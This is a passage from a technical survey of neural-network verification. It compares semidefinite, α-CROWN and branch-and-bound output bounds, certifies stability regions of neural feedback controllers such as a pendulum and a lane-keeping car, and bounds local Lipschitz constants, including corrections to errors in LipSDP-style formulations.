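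Coupling reduced the average width of y₁ from 182.2 to 128.2, and better intervals then reduced it to 93.1. Across the five outputs, better intervals reduced the average widths by a further 27 to 30 per cent, about as much as coupling did.

Coupling made each output bound about 29 times slower to compute, while better intervals increased the solver time only from 239 to 258 seconds, not counting the propagation. The analyst runs the propagation once per network and can reuse its intervals for every output bound.

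A fourth version would use exact ReLU constraints and refined intervals but no coupling. If its final programs took about as long as those of the first version, each output bound would take about 8 seconds once the propagation was complete. Khalife and colleagues do not report this version. Without its results, we can't tell whether refined intervals alone would still narrow the outputs by nearly 30 per cent, or whether part of that gain depends on the coupling.

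The choice to start from interval propagation is also untested. An analyst could instead start from α-CROWN's intervals, since the whole α-CROWN analysis took only 3.1 seconds per network, and use semidefinite programs to improve them. Some of the 39.3 and 61.9 per cent reductions might then turn out to be achievable without semidefinite programming.

### What the refined intervals do for α-CROWN

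Khalife and colleagues also gave the refined intervals to α-CROWN, which made its output intervals about 33 per cent narrower. α-CROWN normally computes its own hidden intervals by linear propagation, so the refined ones must have been tighter for at least some important neurons.

For y₁, a 33 per cent reduction would lower α-CROWN's average width from 373.3 to about 250, closing a little under half of the gap to the full semidefinite method. That is still wider than the 182.2 from exact ReLU constraints with plain interval propagation. Loose intervals therefore explain part of α-CROWN's excess width, but a large part also comes from how it combines the neurons after the intervals are fixed. Intervals from the richer set of directions might have helped α-CROWN more, so the share due to intervals could be larger than this test shows.

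The six-neuron network shows the second effect in isolation, since both methods start with exact intervals for the first layer. The semidefinite program still gives the tighter bound on z₁ because, unlike linear propagation, it can use products such as x₁w₁ and x₂w₂, which relate the ReLU outputs to the inputs they share.

This fits the finding of Chiu and colleagues that α-CROWN's looseness at each layer comes from the box around the pre-activations. Refining the intervals shrinks the box, but its sides stay parallel to the axes, so it cannot exclude a combination of pre-activations whose values are each possible separately but not together.

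### Putting semidefinite bounds inside linear propagation

Semidefinite programming can also be used to derive linear bounds for the hidden layers in advance. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) does this for inputs perturbed within a Euclidean ball. It encloses a layer's pre-activations in both a box and an axis-aligned ellipsoid. For this set, the semidefinite relaxation gives an explicit formula for a family of linear bounds. Back-substitution uses these bounds in place of the usual lines, without calling a semidefinite solver. In the experiments, it ran on networks with up to 65,000 neurons.

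A weight matrix generally rotates an ellipsoid, and enclosing the result in another axis-parallel ellipsoid can enlarge it greatly. Chiu and colleagues keep the rotated set instead. Their derivation then requires

σI ⪰ DWᵀΛWD,

where D contains the lengths of the previous ellipsoid's semi-axes, W is the weight matrix, Λ is a diagonal matrix of multipliers, and σ is a number that should be as small as possible. Checking this condition exactly would again require a large semidefinite program. They replace it with a stronger condition that is easy to compute. No eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix exceeds its largest row sum of absolute values, so it is enough for σ to be at least that sum. The method also rescales the rows and columns to make the sum smaller, and optimizes the scaling together with the multipliers.

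These methods are faster than the full semidefinite program but somewhat less tight. The evidence for them comes from image classifiers under Euclidean perturbations, where boxes are especially loose approximations. It does not show how the methods would perform on the input set of φ₁, which is itself a box.

### The case for branch and bound

Branch and bound is an alternative to such computationally demanding bounds. It splits a problem into smaller cases and bounds each one separately. The cases can be parts of the input set, or the active and inactive states of an unstable neuron. Khalife and colleagues concede that a complete verifier such as α,β-CROWN, which combines this search with α-CROWN's bounds, can find tighter or even exact output sets if it has enough time. Their method computes sound bounds in a single pass, and they argue that the offline computation it requires is acceptable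 for safety-critical uses.

Competition results support the case for branch and bound. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools again combined linear propagation on GPUs with branch and bound. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved each of the first 14 ACAS Xu instances in their list in 1.5 to 2.4 seconds. CORA solved the same instances in 2 to 7.2 seconds, although its single-pass output intervals for φ₁ were more than 50 times as wide as those from the full semidefinite method. But the competition tests whether tools can decide if a given property holds, which can be much easier than finding a narrow interval for every output. Khalife and colleagues also verified φ₁, φ₃ and φ₄ for all networks to which these properties apply, splitting the inputs where a single program was not enough.

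Branch and bound does not always make up for loose bounds. Chiu and colleagues tested Euclidean perturbations of radius 32/255 on CNN-A-Adv, a CIFAR-10 image classifier, and limited branch and bound to 150 seconds per image. α-CROWN verified 0.5 per cent of the images, and β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound to it, verified 12.5 per cent in an average of 122 seconds. Chiu and colleagues' tighter bounds verified 39.5 per cent in 25 seconds without branch and bound, and 49 per cent with it. Attacks showed that no method could verify more than 63.5 per cent.

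Branch and bound can also refine hidden intervals as it runs. According to *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), existing programs usually compute these intervals once at the start and reuse them for every subproblem, because recomputing them would take too long. But each subproblem adds linear inequalities on the input, for example from assuming that a neuron is inactive.

Suppose the input box has centre x̂ and half-widths εⱼ, and a subproblem adds the inequality gᵀx + h ≤ 0. If linear propagation has already given the lower bound aᵀx + c for a hidden neuron, the best constant lower bound on the smaller region is the maximum over β ≥ 0 of

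(a + βg)ᵀx̂ − Σⱼ |aⱼ + βgⱼ| εⱼ + c + βh.

This function is concave and piecewise linear in the single variable β. Zhou and colleagues find its maximum exactly by sorting the points where the linear pieces meet, without a general linear-programming solver. The calculation serves the same purpose as the linear programs over Pⁱ, but it requires little enough computation to repeat for many neurons and subproblems. An even faster version shrinks the input box and re-evaluates the stored linear bounds. On one network, it updated the hidden intervals in 0.3 seconds per subproblem, whereas a full propagation could take 10 seconds. In some cases, the method reduced the number of subproblems by as much as 96 per cent.

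Semidefinite refinement could supply the starting intervals for such a search. Khalife and colleagues point out that polytope propagation needs to run only once, before the first split. Each subproblem covers part of the original input set, so the refined intervals remain valid there.

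## Feedback loops: assuming an interval and then proving it

In a feedback loop, the local sectors hold only while the state stays in some region, and the analyst has to find that region. When bounding a network's output, by contrast, the analyst already knows the input set.

To avoid this circularity, the analyst assumes an interval for every first-layer pre-activation and derives the sectors from it. A semidefinite program then searches for a region that trajectories cannot leave and in which the assumed intervals hold. If it finds one, the assumption is true for every trajectory that starts there. Otherwise, the analyst can try another interval.

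### A loop with one state

Consider the loop

x(k+1) = 1.5x(k) − tanh(x(k)).

Without the controller, the state grows by half at every step. The controller is a single tanh neuron whose output is subtracted.

If we write tanh x = gx, each step multiplies the state by 1.5 − g. The global sector allows factors up to 1.5, so it cannot prove convergence.

Now assume |x| ≤ δ. The local sector raises the least gain to tanh(δ)/δ, so the factor is at most 1.5 − tanh(δ)/δ. This bound is below 1 exactly when tanh(δ)/δ > 0.5, which holds for δ below about 1.915. The next state is then smaller in magnitude than the current one, so it also lies in [−δ, δ] and the same bound applies. Every trajectory that starts with |x| < 1.915 therefore converges to zero.

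This is the exact region of attraction. At x ≈ 1.915, the controller exactly cancels the growth, so the state doesn't move. Beyond that point, the gain is below 0.5, so the state grows.

The semidefinite program reaches the same answer. With V = x², w = tanh x and a multiplier of 4, the identity

(1.5x − w)² − x² + 4(w − 0.5x)(x − w) = −3(w − 0.5x)²

holds for all x and w. The first two terms are the change in V over one step, and the third is the sector constraint with lower slope 0.5. Because that constraint is nonnegative on the graph, V cannot grow. For any lower slope above 0.5, the same multiplier makes the left-hand side strictly negative unless x and w are both zero, which proves that V decreases.

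### The stability theorem

Yin and colleagues generalize this argument to a linear plant with several states and a network with several layers. The loop x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bf(x(k)) has an equilibrium x*, where the pre-activations are v* and the activation outputs are w*. As in the offset local sectors, Δ denotes deviation from equilibrium, so Δx = x − x*.

The analysis has five steps.

1. For each first-layer neuron i, choose a half-width δᵢ and assume that its pre-activation stays within δᵢ of its equilibrium value.
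2. Propagate these intervals through the remaining layers.
3. Compute an offset local sector [αᵢ, βᵢ] for every neuron in the network.
4. Search for a positive definite matrix P and nonnegative multipliers λᵢ that satisfy the two matrix inequalities below.
5. If the search succeeds, the ellipsoid of all states with (x − x*)ᵀP(x − x*) ≤ 1 is a certified region.

The function V(x) = (x − x*)ᵀP(x − x*) is a Lyapunov function, a measure of the distance from the equilibrium that shrinks along trajectories. The first matrix inequality makes it shrink:

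FᵀPF − EᵀPE + RᵀS(λ)R ≺ 0.

All its matrices act on the stacked vector (Δx, Δw).

- F gives the next state's deviation, AΔx + BWᴸ⁺¹Δwᴸ, so FᵀPF is the quadratic form of V at the next step.
- E selects Δx, so EᵀPE is the quadratic form of V now.
- R computes (Δv, Δw), because every pre-activation is a linear function of the state and the activation outputs.
- S(λ) has diagonal blocks −diag(αᵢβᵢλᵢ) and −diag(λᵢ), and off-diagonal blocks ½diag((αᵢ + βᵢ)λᵢ). Its quadratic form is the sum of λᵢ(Δwᵢ − αᵢΔvᵢ)(βᵢΔvᵢ − Δwᵢ) over all neurons.

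The second inequality is the containment condition. For each first-layer neuron i, with Wᵢ the corresponding row of W¹, the matrix with rows (δᵢ², Wᵢ) and (Wᵢᵀ, P) must be positive semidefinite. This is equivalent to

WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ ≤ δᵢ².

The left-hand side is the square of the largest value of WᵢΔx on the ellipsoid. The condition therefore keeps the ellipsoid inside the set of states where the assumed interval holds. The matrix form is useful because it is linear in P, whereas the formula contains P⁻¹.

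Deeper layers need no containment condition. If the first-layer intervals hold, interval propagation guarantees all the others.

The proof closes the circle by induction over time. Suppose that x(k) lies in the ellipsoid. By the containment condition, the first-layer pre-activations lie in their assumed intervals, so every neuron satisfies its sector constraint at step k. The sum of the sector terms is then nonnegative, and the first inequality gives

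V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) ≤ −ε‖x(k) − x*‖²

for some ε > 0. Since V does not increase, x(k+1) also lies in the ellipsoid, and the argument applies to the next step. Adding the inequality over all steps shows that the squared distances ‖x(k) − x*‖² have a sum of at most 1/ε. They must therefore tend to zero, which means that the trajectory converges.

The same proof covers controllers that measure only y = Cx instead of the full state, with W¹C replacing W¹ in both inequalities.

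### Why the ellipsoid has to fit

In the one-state loop, a shrinking |x| automatically keeps the state in the assumed interval. With more states this can fail. Add a second state that pushes the first:

x₁(k+1) = 1.5x₁(k) − tanh(x₁(k)) + x₂(k),
x₂(k+1) = 0.5x₂(k).

The controller's only input is x₁. At the initial state (0, 4), the pre-activation is zero, in the middle of any interval the analyst might assume. But the next values of x₁ are 4, 7.0 and 10.5, and the trajectory diverges.

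If the assumed interval is |x₁| ≤ 1.75, some quadratic function V decreases at every state in the strip |x₁| ≤ 1.75. From the point (0, 4), which lies in the strip, the first step decreases V but takes the state out of the strip, where the sector no longer applies. The certified region therefore has to be a level set of V that fits inside the strip, rather than the whole strip.

### Choosing the size of the interval

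Yin and colleagues point out a trade-off in choosing the half-width δ. Increasing δ widens the strip that must contain the ellipsoid, so the ellipsoid can be larger, but it also loosens the sectors, which makes it harder to prove that V decreases.

For the two-state loop, the table gives the area of the largest ellipse that satisfies both inequalities.

| δ | Lower slope of the sector | Area of the largest ellipse |
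|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.924 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 1.91 |
| 1.5 | 0.603 | 3.31 |
| 1.75 | 0.538 | 3.63 |
| 1.9 | 0.503 | 3.24 |
| 2 | 0.482 | none |

At first the area grows almost in proportion to δ², because the sectors are tight and only the strip limits the ellipse. Near δ = 1.75 the area starts to shrink, because the loosening sector reduces it more than the widening strip increases it. The area is still about 2.9 as δ approaches 1.915, where the program becomes infeasible. This happens because states with x₂ = 0 follow the one-state loop, which no quadratic function can certify beyond that point.

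The analyst must fix δ before solving the semidefinite program, because the sector slopes depend nonlinearly on δ and multiply the unknown λᵢ. Yin and colleagues suggest using one half-width for all first-layer neurons, trying a grid of values up to the largest feasible one, and keeping the value that gives the largest region. Each grid value requires a separate semidefinite program, and the analyst can solve these in parallel because they are independent.

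A common half-width is convenient, but the rows of W¹ usually have different lengths and directions, so the ellipsoid may reach the limit for only a few neurons. The analyst can then shrink the other half-widths to √(WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ), the largest deviation in the ellipsoid, and repeat the propagation. The new sectors all lie inside the old ones, and the old ellipsoid remains feasible with rescaled multipliers, so solving the program again cannot worsen the objective.

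The volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to det(P⁻¹)^½, so maximizing it means minimizing log det P, which is not a convex problem. Yin and colleagues minimize the trace of P instead. The eigenvalues of P are the inverse squares of the semi-axes, so minimizing the trace mainly lengthens the shortest axes. The result depends on the units of the state variables, because rescaling one variable changes its weight in the trace.

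### The pendulum

Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train their pendulum controller, the tanh network with two layers of 32 neurons and no biases. The pendulum has a mass of 0.15 kg and a length of 0.5 m, and the motor can supply at most 0.7 N·m of torque.

The theorem for linear plants doesn't cover two parts of this loop, gravity and the torque limit, but the same method of assuming an interval and then proving it handles both. Gravity acts through sin θ, where θ is the angle from upright. The analysis writes sin θ as θ minus a remainder and assumes |θ| ≤ 0.73 radians. On that range, the remainder lies in the sector [0, 0.087] and has slopes between 0 and 0.2548. The torque limit is a saturation function. Interval propagation gives a bound ū on the torque that the network can request, so the saturation lies in the local sector [0.7/ū, 1].

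With a half-width of 0.1 for the first layer, the program found an ellipse inside both the strip |θ| ≤ 0.73 and the region where the first-layer intervals hold. Yin and colleagues plot the ellipse with simulated trajectories but don't report its area or the solver time.

The global sector could not have given this certificate, but the result does not show how much of the true region of attraction the ellipse covers. The assumed angle range limits the ellipse to about 42 degrees on either side. At rest, a torque of 0.7 newton metres exceeds the torque from gravity up to about 72 degrees, so a controller could in principle recover from larger angles. Part of any gap between the ellipse and the true region may therefore come from the plant model.

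### The vehicle, with constraints across time steps

The second controller steers a car back to its lane at 28 metres per second. The plant's four states are the distance from the lane edge, the heading error, and their rates of change. The network again has two layers of 32 tanh neurons, and the steering angle saturates at 30 degrees. The analysis covers a straight road and an imperfect actuator, which it models as an unknown linear system that can add an error of up to 10 per cent to the steering command.

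For this example, Yin and colleagues compare a description of the neurons that uses only local sectors with one that adds off-by-one constraints. These constraints relate a neuron's input and output at one time step to those at the previous step. They use bounds on the slope of tanh, which a sector through the equilibrium does not capture.

The term from an off-by-one constraint can be negative at a single step, but its sum from the start of the trajectory is always nonnegative. The proof therefore adds the inequalities from step 0 to step N before dropping the constraint terms. This gives V(N+1) ≤ V(0) for every N, which is enough to keep the trajectory in the ellipsoid.

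The constraints also depend on the previous step, so the analysis adds one memory state per neuron, 64 in total, and V becomes a quadratic function of the plant's state and the memory states. The memory states start at zero, so the certified region is the slice of the larger ellipsoid where they are all zero.

| | Local sectors | With off-by-one constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of P | 4.4 | 2.9 |
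| det(P⁻¹) | 3.2 × 10⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁶ |
| Largest feasible half-width | 0.67 | 1.4 |

The first two rows use a half-width of 0.6. The volume of the certified region is proportional to the square root of det(P⁻¹), not to det(P⁻¹) itself, as Yin and colleagues describe it. The added constraints therefore enlarge the region by a factor of about 1.85, rather than 3.4. In four dimensions, that makes its axes 17 per cent longer on average.

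The third row shows how much looser the sectors can become before the analysis fails. The lower sector slope for the first-layer neurons is 0.873 at a half-width of 0.67 but only 0.632 at 1.4. The half-width of 0.6 is close to the limit for the sector-only analysis but well below the limit for the other analysis. If each analysis used its own best half-width, the difference in volume could exceed 1.85.

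Both analyses use the same intervals, so the gain comes from the extra constraints on the neurons and from a Lyapunov function that can depend on the previous step. The experiment introduces these two changes together because the constraints require memory of the previous step.

### Uncertain plants

*Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*, by Zhang and Xu, covers a different kind of uncertainty from the actuator error in the vehicle example. Here the analyst knows only a lower and an upper bound for each entry of A and B. Wear in a tyre or a joint can cause this uncertainty.

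The decrease condition contains products such as AᵀPA, so checking it at the extreme values of the matrix entries does not directly show that it holds for the values in between. Zhang and Xu rewrite the condition as a larger matrix inequality in which A and B appear only linearly. If this inequality holds at every combination of extreme values, it holds for all matrices within the bounds. The containment condition stays the same.

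With n states and m control inputs, there are up to 2^(n(n + m)) combinations, which is 64 for a plant the size of the pendulum and more than a million for one the size of the vehicle. Zhang and Xu therefore derive three simpler conditions that avoid the enumeration. All three are feasible for exactly the same problems, but each is only sufficient for stability.

A certificate for all matrices within the bounds must also work for the nominal ones, so for the same sectors it cannot give a larger ellipsoid than the best one for the nominal plant. Its advantage is that it covers more plants. For larger regions, Zhang and Xu point to earlier work with acausal Zames–Falb multipliers, a broader family of constraints across time steps that relate a neuron's output to later inputs as well as earlier ones.

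### One sector for the whole network

Instead of giving each neuron its own constraint, Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami (2025), in *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback*, compute a single sector for the map from the network's input to its output. They propagate intervals to find the range of each pre-activation, choose lines through the origin that bound each activation on that range, and multiply these lines through the layers. For an input y between 0 and ȳ, the result is

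γ₁y ≤ f(y) ≤ γ₂y.

The network must have no biases, since f(0) has to be zero.

The stability proof requires a positive system, in which states that start nonnegative stay nonnegative. For a plant ẋ = Ax + Bf(Cx) in which B and C have no negative entries, it is enough that the off-diagonal entries of A + γ₁BC are nonnegative, which keeps the states nonnegative, and that all eigenvalues of A + γ₂BC have negative real parts. The true state then never exceeds the state of the stable linear system with matrix A + γ₂BC, so it tends to zero as long as y stays below ȳ.

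As in the theorem with ellipsoids, the last condition needs its own proof. Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues use a linear function vᵀx with positive weights, which decreases along trajectories. If C sums the states, y never exceeds its initial value times the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. A trajectory that starts with y below ȳ divided by this ratio therefore never leaves the range where the sector holds.

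The example has two states and y = x₁ + x₂. The stability check requires an upper slope below about −1.276, and the network satisfies this for y up to 12.2. The best weights have a ratio of about 0.42, which gives the certified region x₁ + x₂ ≤ 5.12 for nonnegative states. Rounding the ratio to three digits instead, 0.417, lowers the limit to about 5.08.

The calculation took 0.0005 seconds. Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues report that the quadratic-constraint method of Yin and colleagues took 1.03 seconds on the same loop and certified a smaller region. Much of the new method's advantage comes from the plant. The method covers only nonnegative states and uses the fact that trajectories of a positive system stay below those of a linear one. Yin and colleagues' ellipsoid has to cover all directions around the equilibrium, and its proof does not use positivity. The new method's region is also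 a triangle rather than an ellipsoid, because it comes from a linear function. The example therefore does not show that one sector for the whole network is tighter than separate sectors for the neurons.

A second method in the same paper took 5.45 seconds and gives the largest region of the three, an ellipse xᵀPx ≤ 32. The algorithm checks that xᵀPx decreases at sample points on the boundary of the ellipse. This is not a proof, since xᵀPx could increase between the samples. The ellipse also extends to x₁ ≈ 16.1 on the axis x₂ = 0, where y is well above 12.2. The sector argument does not cover those states, so only the samples support the claim for them.

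Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues also plot their bounds on the network's output alongside those from CROWN and interval propagation. Interval propagation gives two constants, and CROWN gives two lines that need not pass through the origin. Both can allow a nonzero output at y = 0, so neither can replace a sector in a stability proof. The plot compares output bounds rather than certified regions, so it does not show which kind of propagation would certify more states.

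In a network with several layers, the two approaches can be combined by using CROWN to compute the pre-activation intervals and then using those intervals to compute sectors through the equilibrium. Tighter intervals never give wider sectors, so for a given half-width they cannot make the best ellipsoid smaller.

### How much the ellipsoid costs

The two-state loop provides a direct test of whether ellipsoids limit the result. With δ = 1.75, the best ellipse has an area of 3.63. If the interval and sector stay the same but the region can have any shape, the largest possible region is the set of all states from which x₁ stays within ±1.75 for every sequence of gains between 0.538 and 1. This set is a polygon with an area of about 6.3, so the ellipse misses more than 40 per cent of the area that the same sector could certify.

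The true region of attraction is larger still. For every value of x₂, some values of x₁ lead to convergence, so the region is an unbounded band. For example, the point (4, −3) converges to the origin even though its x₁ is far outside the assumed interval. A better shape cannot include such points, because the analysis requires |x₁| ≤ 1.75 at every step.

In *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) replace the ellipsoid with more general regions. They allow V to be a polynomial in the state and the hidden neurons' outputs. A ReLU network's neuron outputs are piecewise linear functions of the state, so V can have a different formula on each piece.

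A quadratic function with a positive definite P always has its minimum at the equilibrium, but a general polynomial may not. Detailleur and colleagues give a counterexample with the unstable system x(k+1) = 2x(k) on the interval |x| ≤ 1/2. The function V(x) = (x − 2)²(x + 2)²/5 is nonnegative, and because it has a local maximum at zero, it decreases at every step from a nonzero state in the interval. A program that checked only these two properties would wrongly certify the system as stable.

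They offer two remedies. The first restricts V to a family in which every term has its minimum at the equilibrium, which still includes all quadratic functions and many others. The second treats the region itself as an unknown, described by σ(x) ≤ c for a polynomial σ, and requires that no trajectory leave it. Detailleur and colleagues prove that if a continuous V satisfies the nonnegativity and decrease conditions on such a region, then V − V(0) is a valid certificate. The unstable system above fails this test because its trajectories leave every bounded region around the origin.

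With the second remedy, the region also doesn't need to have the shape of a level set of V, and the program can enlarge the region directly. The earlier procedure first finds V and then finds its largest level set inside a region fixed in advance, so it chooses V without regard to the size of that level set.

The combined problem is not convex because the unknowns σ and c multiply other unknowns, so Detailleur and colleagues solve it in alternating steps. They start from a small ellipsoid around the equilibrium, obtained from a linear approximation of the loop. One step fixes the shape σ and increases the level c as far as possible. The next fixes the multipliers of the invariance and decrease conditions and changes the shape, with the constraint that the new region contain the old one. Each step consists of several semidefinite programs, and every feasible one gives a valid region, so the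 analyst can stop at any time.

The demonstration uses a two-state plant whose second state follows x₂(k+1) = 1.05x₂(k) + 0.1 sat(u(k)), where sat limits the control to ±1. Once |x₂| reaches 2, no controller can reduce it, so only a local result is possible. The controller has two layers of five ReLU neurons each, plus two neurons for the saturation. It imitates a model predictive controller, which solves an optimization problem at every step.

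The algorithm stopped after seven iterations with a region described by a polynomial of degree four. This region is smaller than the set of states for which the original controller's optimization problem has a solution, but includes some states outside it. The comparison does not measure the advantage over ellipsoids. The first region in the sequence is an ellipse, but its shape comes from the linear approximation and is not the best one for the network.

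The program uses the exact description of ReLU, so it needs neither sectors nor assumed intervals for the neurons, and any gain in this example comes from the certificate alone. Detailleur and colleagues see the same advantage in their substitutes for tanh and softplus, because the analyst does not have to propagate bounds between layers. However, the polynomials limit the size of the network. The example uses terms of up to degree six for 12 neurons, while the quadratic certificates for the pendulum and the vehicle each covered 64 neurons.

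## Local slope bounds and Lipschitz constants

A stability proof compares every state with one fixed point, the equilibrium. Other questions compare two arbitrary points, for example how much a classifier's scores can differ between any two images in a set. The Lipschitz constant of a network f over a region answers this. It is the largest ratio

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

over all pairs of different points x and x′ in the region. The constant is global if the region is the whole input space and local otherwise. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so practical methods compute upper bounds. For activations with slopes between 0 and 1, the simplest global bound is the product of the norms of the weight matrices.

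### Why a sector is not enough

A sector limits the slopes of chords that start at one chosen point of the activation's graph. Local slope bounds limit the chord between any two points of the graph over the interval [l, u]:

α ≤ (φ(v) − φ(v′))/(v − v′) ≤ β for all v ≠ v′ in [l, u].

The tightest α and β are the smallest and largest derivatives on the interval. For tanh, α is the derivative at the endpoint farther from zero, and β is the derivative at the nearer endpoint, or 1 if the interval contains zero.

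The slope of tanh lies between 0.071 and 0.420 on [1, 2], compared with [0, 1] globally. The sector through the origin on the same interval is [0.482, 0.762]. The two ranges do not overlap, because chords from the origin include the steep part of the curve between 0 and 1.

Using the sector as a slope bound would give a false certificate. For f(x) = x − tanh x on [1, 2], if the slope of tanh is at least α, the Lipschitz constant of f is at most 1 − α. The correct slope bound gives 0.929, which is the exact constant. The sector would give 0.518, which is too small because f rises from 0.238 at x = 1 to 1.036 at x = 2, an average slope of 0.798.

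Papers do not always distinguish sector bounds from slope bounds. *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (Xue, Lindemann and Alur, 2022) calls a function "sector-bounded" if the condition holds between any two points, which makes it a slope bound.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, give the correct general rule, but their formula for tanh always sets β to the slope at the endpoint nearer zero. On [−1, 2] this gives β = 0.420, which is too small because the interval contains zero, where the slope is 1.

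For ReLU, only neurons that are always active or always inactive over their input interval get tighter slope bounds, as with sectors through the origin. An unstable neuron keeps the bound [0, 1], and moving the centre does not help because a slope bound does not depend on a centre.

### The semidefinite program

Run the network on two inputs x and x′, and let Δ now denote the difference between the two runs. The biases cancel, so Δv¹ = W¹Δx, Δvⁱ = WⁱΔwⁱ⁻¹ in later layers, and the output changes by Wᴸ⁺¹Δwᴸ. If neuron i has slope bounds [αᵢ, βᵢ], then

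(Δwᵢ − αᵢΔvᵢ)(βᵢΔvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≥ 0.

The program looks for the smallest ρ and multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 such that

‖Wᴸ⁺¹Δwᴸ‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + Σᵢ λᵢ(Δwᵢ − αᵢΔvᵢ)(βᵢΔvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≤ 0

for all vectors Δx, Δw¹, …, Δwᴸ. For two real runs the sum over the neurons is nonnegative, so the output change is at most √ρ times the input change. With one hidden layer, the condition requires the matrix with the following blocks to be negative semidefinite:

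- top left: −ρI − W¹ᵀ diag(αᵢβᵢλᵢ) W¹
- top right: ½W¹ᵀ diag((αᵢ + βᵢ)λᵢ), with its transpose at the bottom left
- bottom right: W²ᵀW² − diag(λᵢ).

When all neurons share the same global slope bounds, this is LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and three co-authors published in 2019. Xu and Sivaranjani prove the version with neuron-specific slopes and show that narrowing any neuron's slope bounds never loosens the best Lipschitz bound.

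Each slope constraint applies only when both pre-activations lie in the neuron's interval, so both inputs must lie in the region used to compute the intervals. For example, the local Lipschitz constant of tanh on [1, 2] is 0.420, but the ratio |tanh(x) − tanh(x′)| / |x − x′| is 0.762 for x = 1 and x′ = −1, where x′ lies outside the interval.

A Lipschitz constant can certify a classifier's robustness. If the highest score at an image exceeds the next by m, a Lipschitz constant K guarantees that the label stays the same within a distance m/(√2 K) of the image. But if K holds only in a ball of radius ε around the image, the guarantee extends no farther than ε.

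### An error in the original coupling terms

The most accurate variant of LipSDP also had a multiplier for every pair of neurons, as in the pair constraints for output bounds. For slopes between 0 and 1, it assumed that

(Δwᵢ − Δwⱼ)((Δvᵢ − Δvⱼ) − (Δwᵢ − Δwⱼ)) ≥ 0.

*Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) showed that this is false. Suppose one ReLU neuron's pre-activation rises from −1.5 to 0 and another's from 0 to 1. Then Δv = (1.5, 1) and Δw = (0, 1), so the expression equals −1 × 1.5 = −1.5. The paper gives twice this value as −2 instead of −3, but only the sign matters.

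Their other counterexample shows how badly the program can fail. The network

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5

resembles a cosine and has slope 0.93 at x = −1. When x changes, both pre-activations change by the same amount, so the pair constraint reduces to −(Δwᵢ − Δwⱼ)² ≥ 0. This forces both outputs to change equally, and the program certifies an arbitrarily small Lipschitz constant, as if f were constant.

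In an output-bound program, a pair constraint compares two points on the same graph, (vᵢ, wᵢ) and (vⱼ, wⱼ), so the slope bound applies. In a Lipschitz program, Δwᵢ depends on both Δvᵢ and neuron i's starting input, so two neurons can have the same Δv but different Δw.

Pauli and colleagues correct the program by allowing only one multiplier per neuron, as above. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) adopts this version explicitly to avoid the counterexamples, and *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) also states the slope constraint with one multiplier per neuron.

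Xue and colleagues cite a counterexample as proof that the output-bound program of Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas also permits only one multiplier per neuron. Dropping the pair terms from that program is sound but unnecessary, because the program involves a single run of the network. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) still includes the pair terms in their single-run form.

### Computing slopes and multipliers layer by layer

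ECLipsE-Gen-Local, the method of Xu and Sivaranjani, replaces the large program with a sequence of small ones. For a ball of radius δ around an input, it repeats these steps at each hidden layer:

1. Bound how fast each pre-activation can change with the network input. In the first layer, this rate is the length of the neuron's row of W¹, so no slope bounds are needed.
2. Multiply the rate by δ. The pre-activation stays within this distance of its value at the centre.
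3. Compute the neuron's slope bounds from this interval.
4. Choose the layer's multipliers with a small semidefinite program that uses only the weights of this layer and the next.
5. Update a matrix M that summarizes the layers so far. The squared rates for the next layer, with weights W, are the diagonal entries of WM⁻¹Wᵀ.

The computation time grows only linearly with depth. But the method fixes each layer's multipliers before it reaches the later layers, so its bound can be looser than the joint program's.

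### What happens as the region grows

Xu and Sivaranjani varied the radius on random networks with five inputs, 128 neurons per layer and leaky ReLU activations, which have slope 0.01 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. The table gives the bounds from their most accurate variant. The Jacobian is the matrix of the network's partial derivatives, and its norm at the centre is a lower bound on the true constant.

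| Radius | 5 layers | 30 layers | 60 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 1.8 × 10⁶ | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1 | 9.2 | 9.4 × 10⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1/5 | 1.6 | 8.5 × 10⁴ | 9.3 × 10¹¹ |
| 1/25 | 0.95 | 0.0090 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1/125 | 0.30 | 0.0021 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1/625 | 0.235 | 0.0022 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1/3125 | 0.235 | 0.0015 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Jacobian norm at the centre | 0.235 | 0.0015 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Product of weight norms | 67 | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ | 4.3 × 10²¹ |

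At the smallest radius, the bounds match the lower bound to the digits shown. In the deep networks, most of the gain disappears between radius 1/25 and 1/5, where the 30-layer bound grows by a factor of about nine million. This is probably because wide intervals loosen the slope bounds, and looser slope bounds raise the estimated rates and widen the intervals in the next layer.

The fastest variant has a closed-form solution but replaces every positive lower slope bound with zero. Knowing that a neuron's slope is exactly 1 therefore helps little, because the method still allows any slope from 0 to 1. On the five-layer network, the variant's Lipschitz bound never falls below 10.27, even at radius 1/3125.

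The bound depends on the radius in the same way for a trained classifier of handwritten digits with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. At 20 sampled images, the bound was 78.7 for radius 1/2 and within 0.3 per cent of that value for radius 1/8. It fell to between 14.6 and 21.1 only at radius 1/256.

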